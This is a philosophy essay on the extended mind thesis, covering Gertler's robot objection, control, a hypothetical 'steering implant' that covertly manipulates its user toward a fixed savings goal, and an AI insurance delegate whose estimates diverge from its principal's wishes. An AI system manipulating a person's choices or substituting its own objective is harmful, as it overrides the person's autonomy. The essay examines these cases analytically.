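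The payment is yours because you gave the instruction. If a clerk had set up an identical order by mistake, the same record would have produced the same transfer, but you wouldn't have paid anybody. So your only connection to the transfer is something you did in the past. Clark and Chalmers wanted a closer connection. They called the surroundings in Putnam's and Burge's examples passive because those surroundings matter only as part of the thinker's history.

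Gertler considers a rule that a person's behaviour must involve their own body. She thinks it goes against the spirit of Clark and Chalmers's view that the skin isn't special, and she doubts that anyone could find a principled version that excluded the robot but allowed an artificial leg. The rule also doesn't exclude enough. If the information in the robot caused it to hit Otto's knee, his leg would shoot out. His own beliefs would be among the causes of this bodily movement, but it wouldn't be something he did.

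### Requiring awareness or control

The knee example refutes step 3, the claim that whatever someone's mental states directly cause is that person's behaviour. But we would have to reject that claim even if all beliefs were in the head. If Inga remembers that she left the stove on and turns pale, her memory caused the change, but turning pale isn't something she did. Everyone needs some account of how a mental state must cause a movement for the movement to be an action, so Clark and Chalmers can reject step 3 and still hold that Otto's notebook contains some of his beliefs.

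Requiring present awareness would be too strict. A driver on a familiar route may think about dinner all the way and remember none of the turns, but he still drove home. Asking whether something felt like an action doesn't help either. The blog post *Mental actions* argues that even mind-wandering, which feels passive, may consist of actions.

Control is a better criterion. The absent-minded driver stops at red lights and would brake if a child ran out, whereas Otto can't call the robot back or steer it round a hole in the road while he is asleep. Control also gives Gertler the distinction she thought would be hard to find between the robot and an artificial leg, because someone with an artificial leg adjusts each step as they walk, even if the leg isn't attached to their nerves. If Otto were awake and steering the robot through a camera, there would be a fair case for calling its movements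 his, just as a surgeon who operates by remote control is still the one operating.

You can't stop a standing order's payment while you sleep either. That isn't a counterexample, because control matters for what people do themselves, and they can pay through others.

One could also add a similar requirement to the test for an extended mind. Schwengerer, in *Extending Introspection*, notes that Clark and Menary have each proposed a condition of two-way interaction, in which the person and the resource continuously affect each other. A sleeping man and a robot across town fail it. But Schwengerer points out that a paper book would fail it too, because reading a book hardly changes it. Otto does write in his notebook, but the museum's address has not changed since he wrote it down, so a strict version of the condition could rule out the original example. It seems safer to require control for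 actions and leave the conditions for belief unchanged.

### Belief without intention

Another way to block Gertler's conclusion is to say that beliefs can extend but intentions can't. The address in the robot could then be Otto's belief, but the instruction to collect a ticket wouldn't be his intention. The address alone wouldn't make the robot go anywhere, and whatever did would be outside Otto's mind.

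If the parity principle covers the address in Otto's notebook, it is hard to justify excluding a plan written on the next line. Suppose Inga decides on Monday to visit the museum on Thursday. On Tuesday she still intends to go, even when she isn't thinking about it. If Otto writes the same plan in his notebook and sets off when he reads it, the entry seems to do for him what Inga's memory of her decision does for her.

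One possible reason is that people revise their intentions when things change. If Inga wakes up with flu on Thursday, she drops the plan. But a standing order keeps paying rent on a flat you have left until you cancel it, although you no longer intend to pay that landlord. The bank's record is therefore a product of your old intention, not an intention you still have.

But Otto's stored beliefs don't update either. In a later blog post, *Privacy and dispositional beliefs*, Gertler credits Weiskopf with the objection that Otto's entries don't change when he learns something that bears on them. What people have in their heads can also be out of date. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* discusses Ben, whose considered behaviour suggests that he believes a bridge is closed, while his unthinking behaviour suggests he believes it is open. Whichever is his real belief, both states are Ben's.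 Failing to update may make a record a worse candidate for a belief or an intention, but it doesn't distinguish stored beliefs from stored intentions.

Hunter takes a more drastic position in *The Nature of Believing*: he denies that a belief plays a causal role when a person acts on it. If he is right, the fact that a record moves the robot is no evidence that the record is a belief. The same holds for the notebook entry that leads Otto to 53rd Street, so Hunter's view doesn't rescue Clark and Chalmers's argument.

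### Gertler's narrower mind

Gertler accepts step 1 and uses the robot to cast doubt on step 2. But her main target is an assumption the argument makes in moving to step 3, that standing beliefs are mental states. In the published version, *Overextending the mind?* (2007), she blames this assumption for the trouble and concludes that only occurrent attitudes and experiences make up the mind. On this view, neither Inga's memory of the address nor Otto's notebook is part of its owner's mind. The draft softens this slightly by calling stored states mental in a derivative sense, because they can become or influence conscious thoughts.

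Gertler has reasons that don't depend on the robot. One resembles Martin Davies's worry that anybody can read a notebook. Suppose Otto has a twin, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease, and the two share a notebook without keeping track of who wrote what. If the entries are beliefs, Ingo can find out what Otto believes the same way Otto can. Gertler thinks that people's special access to their own minds is clearest for occurrent thoughts, which Otto and Ingo don't share. Clark would probably give the same answer he gave Davies, that two personalities could share memories.

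Clark and Chalmers objected in advance that a self made only of current states would have no continuity over time. Gertler answers with an analogy to a car factory. The cars belong together because the same factory made them, although the factory isn't a car. Otto's thoughts could likewise belong together because the same living body produces them, even if the stored states they come from are not part of his mind. She says this is only a sketch, but it shows that what connects a person's thoughts needn't be a thought.

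Gertler's view has more trouble with the absent-minded driver, who turns left because he knows the way home, though he isn't thinking about it. If only occurrent states are mental, either this knowledge is occurrent without his noticing, or nothing in his mind explains why he turned left. Gertler hasn't settled which she would say. In *A hypothesis*, another of her posts, she finds problems with several ways of defining the distinction, and in a comment on the later post she says that she may end up tying "occurrent" to consciousness. That would push her towards saying that nothing in the driver's mind explains the turn. This is a lot to accept in order to keep the robot's errand from being Otto's, when requiring control does the same and leaves Inga's memory of the address in her mind.

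Even if Gertler is right, she hasn't ruled out every kind of extension. *Two versions of the extended mind thesis* distinguishes a claim about standing states from the claim that the physical basis of mental features can be outside the body. Her restriction removes the first, but a conscious thought could still depend on equipment outside the head unless a separate reason rules that out.

### Nothing to endorse

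If we reject step 3, the errand isn't Otto's, but the plan stored in the robot still might be. The reliance conditions should help us decide whether it is, but they were written for someone who looks things up, and Otto doesn't do that here.

The constant-use criterion hardly applies on Wednesday, when Otto neither acts nor consults anything. The robot uses the record every time, but that makes the record look more like part of the robot than of Otto.

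The easy access condition is simpler to satisfy, because Otto can ask the robot about its plans whenever he is awake. But the errand did not depend on his access, since the robot would have gone to 53rd Street even if he had been unable to consult it for a month.

The robot differs from the notebook on automatic endorsement. Otto is supposed to accept an entry when he retrieves it. A chatbot user who checks every answer fails this condition, but Otto neither meets nor fails it, because he never retrieves the plan and so never accepts or refuses it. We could ask instead whether he *would* have endorsed the plan if he had looked. Suppose that on Tuesday a friend tells him the exhibition is terrible and he loses interest. If the plan were in his notebook, he would read it on Wednesday, think "not any more", and stay at home, whereas the robot goes anyway.

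A defender could reply, correctly, that automatic endorsement was never much of a check, since Otto doesn't deliberate about his entries and the driver doesn't endorse each turn. But reading an entry at least gave Otto a chance to reject it if he had changed his mind, even if he wasn't suspicious of it.

Only prior endorsement, the condition that Clark and Chalmers doubted, connects Otto to the errand. He decided on Monday that the robot should fetch a ticket, but how much this shows depends on how specific the decision has to be. Gertler imagines a woman, Elsa, whose conscious beliefs an evil demon controls, and argues that the demon could meet all four conditions and so count as part of Elsa's mind. To satisfy prior endorsement, Gertler supposes that Elsa once willingly gave the demon control of her thoughts, mistaking it for a good creature.

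This stretches the condition, which requires that Otto endorsed the information itself. Gertler admits that Elsa may never have endorsed any of the particular beliefs. In Britain, you fix the amount of a standing order yourself, while with a direct debit the company you are paying decides how much to collect. Otto's robot, which acts on his stored intentions, is like a standing order. A system that forms new plans under a general permission is more like a direct debit, and what Otto endorsed on Monday doesn't settle whether those plans are his.

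Missing the moment of endorsement may matter less when the person is still involved. In her later post, Gertler replaces the notebook with a computer at Otto's house, linked to his brain by satellite. It scans his thoughts, keeps his information and plans up to date, and supplies what he needs. Sometimes it gives him a conscious thought about where the museum is, and sometimes it detects that he has set out for the museum and just guides him towards 53rd Street.

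When the computer guides him like this, Otto endorses the address no more than he did on the sofa. Still, the walk seems to be his own. He set out for the museum, and if he stops at a corner and wonders where he was going, the computer reminds him. If he has lost interest in the exhibition by then, he can turn round and go home.

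## A planner implanted in the head: the parity test applied to an optimizer

The computer in Gertler's later example adjusts as Otto's desires change, but a system with a fixed objective might keep him walking after he had lost interest in the exhibition. To apply the parity principle to such a system, we imagine it inside the head and ask whether we would hesitate to call what it does part of the person's thinking.

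### Two implants

The implant in Clark and Chalmers's example only rotates shapes, and the person chooses each time whether to use it or to imagine the rotation. Suppose instead that Inga has an implant that plans.

One version of the implant, the planning implant, detects what its user currently wants and searches for ways to get it. On a free Saturday, she wants to see an exhibition, avoid the crowds and spend less than $40. The implant searches possible plans for the day, and a few good ones come to her mind, much as ideas usually do. She picks one or ignores them all. If the train isn't running, the implant finds a bus, and if she loses interest in exhibitions, it stops looking for them.

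The other version, the steering implant, has the fixed objective of growing her savings. It runs the same kind of search but scores each possible day by how much money she would have left, and it shifts her choices instead of giving her options. As she reaches for her coat, the implant brings the ticket price to mind. If that doesn't stop her, it makes her notice that her feet ache. She stays at home and thinks she simply changed her mind.

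Both implants are optimizers, but they differ in where their goals come from and in whether they leave the choice to Inga. An implant could also combine features of the two, such as having a fixed objective but only making suggestions.

### Would we hesitate?

There is little reason to doubt that planning done by the implant would be cognitive, because people already plan by imagining the consequences of different choices. Clark and Chalmers discuss plug-in modules for extra short-term memory or geometric reasoning, and hold that the resulting processes would be "just as cognitive as if they had been there all along". Clark later added a Martian born with the shape-rotating machinery, whose rotations we would readily call mental. Likewise, if a Martian were born with the planning implant, we would consider the Martian good at planning.

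If a Martian were born with the steering implant, we might simply consider it thrifty. Humans also have drives they never chose, such as hunger, which draws our attention to food whether we like it or not. This comparison is probably the best argument for counting the steering implant as part of Inga's mind. One could object that Inga's implant has the wrong history, since somebody else installed it and set its objective. But Clark and Chalmers give history only a supporting role in deciding what counts as a belief, and want features of the present to carry "the main burden". Excluding the implant because of its history would depart from their approach.

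If we do hesitate, the parity principle doesn't count against the implant. It requires us to include whatever we would accept without hesitation, but not to exclude everything else. Recalling a price, noticing an ache and weighing up a day out are all cognitive processes, so our doubt is about whether Inga is the one directing them.

Clark and Chalmers touch on a similar doubt in a footnote quoting Maureen McHugh's novel *China Mountain Zhang*. The narrator used to get information from a computer system only while plugged in, so he knew which thoughts were his. Now the information also comes to him when he is unplugged, and he wonders how he can tell "what is system and what is Zhang". If the system only stores facts, his uncertainty may show how completely it has become part of his thinking. Inga can't tell the difference either, but she would also be unable to tell if she were being successfully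 steered.

### Planning and habit in the brain

Brains may already contain a separate optimizer. If they do, we can't reject an implanted planner as part of the mind because it is one, though perhaps that is why we hesitate. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) argues that animals choose actions in two ways, and models both with the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the theory of learning which actions lead to reward.

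In the simplest case, a hungry rat must press a lever and then go to a food tray. Here, the value of an action is the probability that it will eventually lead to food if the rat chooses as well as possible afterwards. The two systems estimate this value differently.

Tree search uses a learned map of which action leads where. It values the lever press by working out what the press will probably produce, and then the best action available from there. If a press delivers a pellet nine times in ten, and going to the tray then always secures it, the press has a value of 0.9. Searching takes effort, and errors build up with each step, but the value of the press changes at once if the rat stops wanting the pellets.

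Caching stores a single number for each action in each situation. After a lever press, the system moves the number for that press towards the value stored for the situation that followed. Over many trials, the number for pressing the lever comes to reflect the value of the food. Looking up the number is quick, but it doesn't record which food it stands for, so it stays high if that food loses its appeal.

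Experimenters can tell these systems apart by training rats to press a lever for food and then making the food unattractive, either by letting the rats eat their fill of it or by pairing it with illness. They test the rats without delivering any food, so the rats can't learn anything new from pressing. Moderately trained rats press less, as tree search predicts. After extensive training on a single lever, rats keep pressing for food they no longer want, as caching predicts. But rats that learn two actions for two different foods still work less for the food made unattractive, even after extensive training.

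Brain damage can separate the systems too. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, stay sensitive even after extensive training, while damage to part of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive. *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control* (Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) reports related evidence in humans. Disrupting the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex made people rely more on cached values and less on planning.

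Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses whichever estimate is less uncertain. In their simulations, tree search gave the less uncertain estimates early on, because it immediately applied each new experience to every action. After long practice on the single lever, caching gave the less uncertain estimate for pressing it, because it avoided the errors that build up in a search.

Researchers still dispute much of this. Lei and Solway (2022), in *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, write that it isn't clear how a single decision emerges when the systems disagree. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* describes a newer model that weighs the benefits and drawbacks of planning, with uncertainty as only one input. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that the behavioural test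 can also mislead, because experimenters who don't make the outcome unattractive enough can mistake planned actions for habits.

The parity argument doesn't depend on how researchers settle these disputes. Tree search chooses actions by how well they serve a goal and can find another route when one is blocked, yet nobody would say that a rat capable of this has a second animal in its head. So being an optimizer doesn't by itself stop something from being part of a mind. Tree search also uses the rat's current wants, which makes it a close natural counterpart of the planning implant.

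Caching can keep a rat working for food it doesn't want, which makes it look more like the steering implant. But on Daw and colleagues' account, both systems "are pursuing identical rational ends", so a cached value is an out-of-date estimate of what is good for the rat rather than a rival goal. These shared ends are an assumption of their model more than a finding, and they contrast their account with ones in economics in which impulses interfere with a more rational controller.

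We can test the implants in a similar way. Suppose Inga inherits a fortune and stops caring about saving. The planning implant immediately starts including expensive days out. The steering implant carries on as before, and when she learns to ignore ticket prices, it finds another way to keep her at home. An old habit of thrift might also keep her at home for a while, but it wouldn't search for new ways to do so once she had learned to resist it.

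### Interests that bargain

The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes something closer to rival goals inside one person. According to *Breakdown of Will*, a review of his book of the same name, he sees the will as a bargaining situation in which "partially cooperating interests" compete to be selected.

Ainslie starts from evidence that people's preferences change as rewards get closer. He models this by dividing the size of a reward by 1 + kD, where D is the delay and k measures impatience. If D is in days and k is 1 (unrealistically impatient, but it keeps the sums simple), $50 in ten days is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and $100 in thirteen days is worth 100/14, or about 7.1. The person therefore plans to wait for the $100. Ten days later, the $50 is available at once and worth 50, but the $100 is still three days away and worth only 25. The person now takes the $50, although they have learned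 nothing new. Someone who discounted by the same percentage every day would never make this switch.

Ainslie uses "interest" to mean roughly the group of behaviours that a particular kind of reward keeps going. A smoker has a long-term interest in being healthy and a short-term interest in the next cigarette. He throws away the packet in the morning and goes out to buy another at night. He does better if he treats tonight's choice as a precedent, because by giving in he would then lose confidence about all the other nights. He may settle on a compromise, such as smoking only at weekends. Ainslie compares this to bargaining because each interest gets part of what it would get if it won outright, and the arrangement lasts only while it serves both well enough.

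Both interests are the smoker's, even though they conflict and he finds new ways to pursue each when blocked. So a conflicting objective isn't enough to put something outside a mind either. This helps the case for counting the steering implant as part of the mind.

But the smoker finds an open shop at midnight with the same memory and intelligence he uses to plan how to quit, so his interest in smoking isn't a separate planner. He also enjoys the cigarette. The steering implant does its own planning, and it can meet its objective by adding money to an account Inga no longer cares about.

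### Hands and thoughts that people disown

In a neurological condition called anarchic hand, one hand makes purposeful movements that the patient doesn't intend and can't easily stop. It may undo buttons that the other hand has just done up. The usual cause is damage to the frontal lobes or to the fibres that join the two halves of the brain. Patients typically accept that the hand is theirs but deny that they are controlling it.

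We have good reason to believe them. Yet whatever controls the hand is inside the skull, and it probably involves some cognition, since it has to locate a button and guide the fingers to it. So a process can be in someone's head and be cognitive without its results being that person's actions. The hand isn't much of an optimizer, though, because it often just responds to whatever is within reach.

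Thought insertion is a symptom, most often of schizophrenia, in which people believe that some of the thoughts in their minds are somebody else's. In 1970 the psychiatrist C. S. Mellor reported the case of a patient who said that the thoughts of the television presenter Eamonn Andrews came into her mind. We don't accept her description, because her own brain produced the thoughts. If she can be wrong in thinking that they aren't hers, Inga can be wrong in thinking that the decision to stay at home was entirely her own.

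Clark briefly compares a person who suspects aliens of inserting her thoughts with a version of Otto who wrongly distrusts his notebook, because both treat a reliable source with the caution people usually reserve for perception. Clark thinks this distrust puts the notebook outside Otto's mind. He doesn't say the same about the person's thoughts, and it would be hard to accept that they stopped being hers because she mistrusted them. Being on guard against a thought therefore doesn't show that it belongs to somebody else.

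In Clark's example of two personalities with the same childhood memories, the memories are in one brain but arguably belong to two people. Clark admits that how to describe such patients is open to doubt, but if his description is even coherent, knowing which head a memory is in doesn't tell us how many people it belongs to.

### Who has the final say

Keith Butler objected that Inga doesn't have to look at anything to recall the address. He also argued that "the locus of computational and cognitive control" is inside the head. A notebook entry may affect what Otto does, but his brain always makes the final choice. Butler concluded that this could distinguish a real cognitive system from the things it uses.

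Clark replies by applying the same criterion within the brain. If the frontal lobes make the final choice, only they would count as the mind. If no part of the brain makes the final choice, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett has sometimes suggested, there would be no mind. Inga's stored knowledge makes no decisions either, yet without her memories and standing beliefs, little would be left of her except control processes working on whatever she was conscious of at the time.

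The steering implant makes Butler's criterion look even worse. The implant is inside Inga's head, and on many Saturdays it has final control. If final control made something the real cognitive system, the implant would be Inga's mind on those days, and the rest of her brain would be something it used.

Clark's reply shows that a process can be part of the mind without having control, but not that control is irrelevant when a process takes it away from the person. Inga still makes the decision when she remembers the museum's address. Control is a poor test of whether a process is cognitive, but it can still matter to whether a choice is hers, just as it mattered to whether the robot's errand counted as Otto's action.

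### Cognitive, but whose?

The parity principle may show that a process is cognitive without showing whose process it is. Clark writes that the principle "merely identifies a state or process as cognitive", but he is contrasting this with the stronger claim that the entries in Otto's notebook work like beliefs. He isn't discussing whose process it is.

We don't notice the gap in Otto's case because the notebook has no aims and nobody else is using it to decide where to go. If it contributes to anyone's thinking, it contributes to his. Imagining something inside the head also hides the gap, because the processes in a person's head are usually that person's own. But Clark and Chalmers deny that the skull has any special importance, so they can't use the steering implant's location in Inga's skull to show that what it does is her doing.

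A defender could point to the principle's opening words, "as we confront some task", and argue that the principle already accounts for ownership. If Inga is confronting the task, anything that passes the test is part of *her* way of dealing with it. This works for the planning implant, which searches for the kind of Saturday she wants. But the steering implant is solving a different problem, how to get her to spend less, and we are still trying to find out whether that is also her problem.

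### Rowlands on what makes a process one's own

The philosopher Mark Rowlands, who defends extended cognition, treats ownership as part of what makes a process cognitive. Rowlands (2009), in *Extended cognition and the mark of the cognitive*, offers four conditions that are together sufficient:

1. The process transforms structures that carry information.
2. Its proper function is to make available information that would otherwise be unavailable.
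3. It does this by producing a representation in a subject, such as a perception or a belief.
4. The process belongs to that subject.

Rowlands needs the fourth condition because of examples like a telescope. Its mirrors turn one image into another, which lets an astronomer see Saturn's rings. The telescope meets the first three conditions, but it seems wrong to say that cognition happens inside it. Rowlands traces this reaction to the idea that every cognitive process must have an owner. He admits that ownership is one of the hardest parts of the subject to explain, but argues that it is just as hard for people who think cognition happens only in the brain.

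Rowlands proposed an explanation in a book the following year. According to Madary's review of the book, *The New Science of the Mind*, Rowlands argues that a process doesn't belong to someone just because it is located inside them. On his view, an unconscious process belongs to a person to the extent that it eventually affects thinking the person can be conscious of.

The planning implant easily meets this standard, because its results come to Inga's mind as options. But the steering implant meets it too, because the price of a ticket and the ache in her feet both become conscious. And since Rowlands makes ownership a matter of degree, the implant becomes more her own the more it steers her. This is a serious weakness if an account of ownership is meant to distinguish helping someone think from manipulating them.

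Madary also notes that Rowlands requires a cognitive process to belong to an organism. If "organism" means a living thing, the steering implant can't have cognitive processes of its own. Its processes are either Inga's or not cognitive at all, so the implant can't be a second thinker in her head. The requirement would rule out artificial agents as thinkers, but a functionalist has no reason to accept it.

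Robert Rupert, who raised the phonebook problem, thinks Rowlands's account includes too much. In his review of Rowlands's *The New Science of the Mind*, Rupert points out that he can think about Sweden without having been there, because a long chain of causes running through the media and other people connects his thoughts to the country. On Rowlands's account, the whole chain would seem to be part of Rupert's thinking. Rupert would identify the owner by looking for a lasting, integrated system whose parts work together to produce intelligent behaviour. He argues that such systems are mostly inside human bodies.

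That may exclude Otto's notebook, but it won't exclude an implant that stays in Inga's brain for years and contributes to most of her decisions. The steering implant could qualify as easily as the planning implant. Rupert may accept this, since he argues in *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science* that cognitive science has no separate level of explanation for persons. Whose process something is would then depend only on which system it is part of. This gives a clear answer about the steering implant, but it doesn't explain why Inga might reasonably want it removed.

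### Frankfurt on identifying with a desire

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) offers a way to explain her complaint. Frankfurt distinguishes between having a desire and wanting that desire to move you. He imagines an addict who craves a drug but wants to resist the craving. When the craving wins, the man can say that a force other than his own made him take the drug, even though the craving was in his own mind. Another addict has the same craving but is happy to act on it, and the desire is fully his because he identifies with it.

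The planning implant poses no special difficulty on Frankfurt's account, because it suggests ways to satisfy desires that Inga already has. The status of the steering implant depends on whether she wants its influence. If she had it fitted because she spends too much, and is still glad when it keeps her at home, its influence is something like her own thrift with mechanical help. If she wants to be rid of it, it is like the unwilling addict's craving. The implant could change from the first case to the second when she inherits her fortune, even though the device itself stays the same. Frankfurt's account seems to explain our hesitation about the implant better than Rowlands's does.

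The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it isn't obvious why it should have more authority to represent the person. Frankfurt later answered that the person has to be wholeheartedly committed, with no remaining conflict about the matter.

The steering implant could produce that commitment as well. If Inga resented the implant, she might have it removed and start spending again, so making her glad of it would be an effective way to protect her savings. Frankfurt was prepared to say that it doesn't matter how someone came to endorse a desire. On that view, if the steering succeeded completely, the desires it produced would be her own. John Christman and others add the condition that the person didn't object to how the desire developed, or wouldn't have objected if they had known. This gives a better answer about Inga, but it relies partly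 on the past, which Clark and Chalmers wanted to avoid.

Frankfurt was also writing about desires, whereas an optimizer chooses means. Inga might wholeheartedly want to save money and still not endorse everything the implant does to achieve it. Suppose it makes her forget a friend's birthday so that she won't spend money on a present. She can't have endorsed this beforehand, because she had no idea it would happen. When she finds out, she might decide to keep the implant and still deny that forgetting the birthday was her own doing.

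## A delegate that bargains for its principal: one agent or two

Inga's implants did their work inside her head, but an AI delegate usually works somewhere else. Suppose Otto asks an AI system to insure his flat. The system contacts several insurers, bargains over the price and buys a policy before Otto has read any of it. It seems natural to call this system Otto's agent, and odd to call it part of Otto. The argument behind that reaction is the second-agent objection, which goes roughly like this:

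1. A system that has its own objective and chooses the means to it is an agent.
2. An agent's goals, plans and other states are its own.
3. If someone else relies on those states, however heavily, that doesn't transfer them to that person.
4. So the delegate's states aren't its principal's, and the delegate is no part of its principal.

The word "own" in step 1 matters because the objection works only if the delegate's objective isn't simply its principal's. Being an optimizer isn't enough, since tree search in a rat's brain is an optimizer too, but it serves whatever the rat currently wants.

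Step 2 is weaker than it looks, because a state that belongs to one agent can also belong to another. Olaf's wife remembers his appointment, and if Clark and Chalmers are right, her memory can also serve as his belief. Otto's belief about his policy number could likewise be in the delegate's records. Shared ownership is harder to accept for goals and choices. When Olaf's wife told him to cancel the meeting, that was her opinion, even though he relied on her. The objection is therefore most plausible when restricted to the delegate's goals and choices.

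### Agent or device

To apply step 1, we need a way to tell whether a system has an objective. Daniel Dennett's idea is that we can explain a thing's behaviour either mechanically or by treating it as if it acted on beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) builds on this idea and turns the choice between the two explanations into a calculation.

A "device" description lists how the system responds to each input. An "agent" description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually do whatever serves it best. The observer starts out evenly divided between the two kinds of description, watches the system, and updates by Bayes' rule:

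probability that it is an agent = G / (G + D)

Here G is the probability that the agent descriptions together assign to the behaviour the observer saw, and D is the probability that the device descriptions together assign to it.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions were rules that set the triangle's next move based on its last move and whatever was in front of it. In the agent descriptions, the triangle headed for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent descriptions made its path about 940 times as probable as the device descriptions did. When it ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, the device descriptions made its path far more probable.

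The triangle could be quite inefficient and still count as an agent. On one run it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, and the agent descriptions still did better than the alternatives. On another run it switched balloons halfway, and it still counted as an agent once the researchers allowed for occasional changes of goal. Allowing for such changes is relevant to delegates because a delegate's goals change whenever its principal gives it a new job.

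A system's internal workings do not directly affect the result. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can choose good moves without looking ahead. Describing that network as "it wants to win" is still far simpler than listing its millions of internal settings. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "switch on when it's cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The result also depends on what the observer already knows, as Orseau and colleagues accept.

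*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) reports testing its method only in small grids. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that anyone who infers agency only from outward behaviour ends up treating that behaviour as the mark of agency. It adds that the boundary between a system and its surroundings is often unclear, especially when one system operates inside another.

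Orseau and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the observer has already identified the system. Their method may well classify the delegate alone as an agent, and it may classify Otto and the delegate together as an agent too. We would still not know whether the delegate is part of Otto.

### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. They argue that we should consider what a system would do if things were different, as well as what it does. Their example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. If we look only at what the rock does, we might conclude that it is trying to stop the water, but it isn't an agent on their definition because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

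Their simplest example is a mouse on ice, which can go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, 0.3. Now suppose the experimenters put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and give the mouse a chance to learn this. A mouse that is after the cheese will switch to going left. It should also switch if they keep the cheese mostly on the right but make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the side it didn't choose.

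Further experiments can separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop adjusting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses experiments of this kind to work out which parts of a system are decisions, which are goals, and which decisions belong to the same agent. They prove that the algorithm is correct under certain assumptions, one of which matters a great deal for Otto.

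Under this definition, a thermostat on its own isn't an agent, because if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in cold weather. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change. A system trained by trial and error usually isn't an agent once its training is over, because its policy no longer changes.

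This seems to exclude most delegates, since a language model's internal settings also stay fixed while people use it. But a delegate that learns during a job that an insurer has stopped selling a policy can still change its plan. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) similarly argues that a model with fixed settings can learn from what it reads in a conversation, and so can change its beliefs at least until the conversation ends.

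The delegate could also be described as following one very complicated fixed rule, with the news about the policy as an input, but so could Otto's brain over a short enough period. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeler includes. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that whether any system is an agent depends on a choice of this kind. Describing the delegate as changing its plan is more useful to Otto, because he needs to know what it will do when a policy disappears.

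Step 1 also treats agency as all or nothing, whereas some later researchers measure it by degree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) develops Dennett's idea into a measure of how well we can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares what a system achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

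goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

Suppose Otto's delegate would save him nothing if it chose at random and $100 if it used all its skill. If it actually saves him $60, its score is 0.6. A clumsy delegate can still score 1 if it uses all the skill it has. The score measures how hard a system works at a goal that somebody has given it, so a delegate could score 1 even if the goal were entirely Otto's.

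### Whether the delegate wants anything

A system could pass all these tests without having beliefs or desires. If delegates have no desires, the objection may fail at step 1, because there is no second party for the objective to belong to.

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that a language model could have an objective of its own, and Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that an algorithm's goals always come from outside it, whereas living things set their own. Even if he is right, a goal from outside can still determine what the delegate does when its first plan fails. The goal may also come from the company that built the delegate, so it need not be Otto's.

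Goldstein and Levinstein are more open to the idea. They think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and could then read the position of the pieces from its internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%.

They are less sure that language models have goals. The best evidence for goals comes from coding agents, which break a large job into smaller ones, write the code, test it and try again when something fails. A natural explanation is that the agent wants to finish the job and believes the code still has a bug. But the user's prompt supplies the goal, and each session typically starts with no memory of the last. The agent's training, the developer's instructions and the user's instructions also influence what it does, with no clear order of priority.

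They think instability may be the most serious problem. A small change in a question's wording can change a model's behaviour a lot, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent with its own desires, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different behaviour.

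Neither reply helps someone who wants to count the delegate as part of Otto. If the first is right, Otto deals with a new agent every time he starts a conversation. If the second is right, the delegate's goal is close to Otto's but not the same, because he might be pleased with a bad insurance policy until he had to make a claim.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence doesn't settle whether language models have beliefs and desires. But the objection requires only that a system reliably select its actions by how well they serve some objective. We can then ask whether that objective is Otto's without first deciding whether the system has a mind.

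### Otto's flood cover

Suppose Otto's delegate has to choose between two insurance policies that differ only in price and flood cover. Policy A costs $600 a year and covers floods. Policy B costs $500 and doesn't. Otto values flood cover at $150, and it adds $100 to the price, so he is $50 better off with A. The delegate estimates from his past spending that the cover is worth $80 to him. By that estimate he is $20 better off with B, so the delegate buys B.

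The mistake alone doesn't show that Otto and his delegate wanted different things. If Otto had written in his notebook that his street never floods, he might have bought B himself. Clark and Chalmers would say that he acted on a false belief of his own, like Twin Otto, whose notebook has the wrong address. People also misjudge what they want without a notebook or delegate. Inga might buy B to save money and regret it the first time it rains heavily.

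The one difference is that Twin Otto wrote his mistake down himself, whereas Otto has never seen the $80 figure, let alone agreed to it. This is the phonebook problem again, and a reason to deny that the estimate is Otto's belief. But that reason doesn't depend on the delegate being an agent, since it would apply equally to a figure in a spreadsheet that somebody else had filled in.

Now suppose the insurer withdraws B before the sale goes through. If Otto's notebook read "buy B", it would no longer help him. The delegate keeps searching and finds policy C, which costs $510 and doesn't cover floods. By the delegate's figures, C is better than A by $10, because it saves $90 and the delegate values the lost flood cover at $80. Otto would still prefer A, now by $60.

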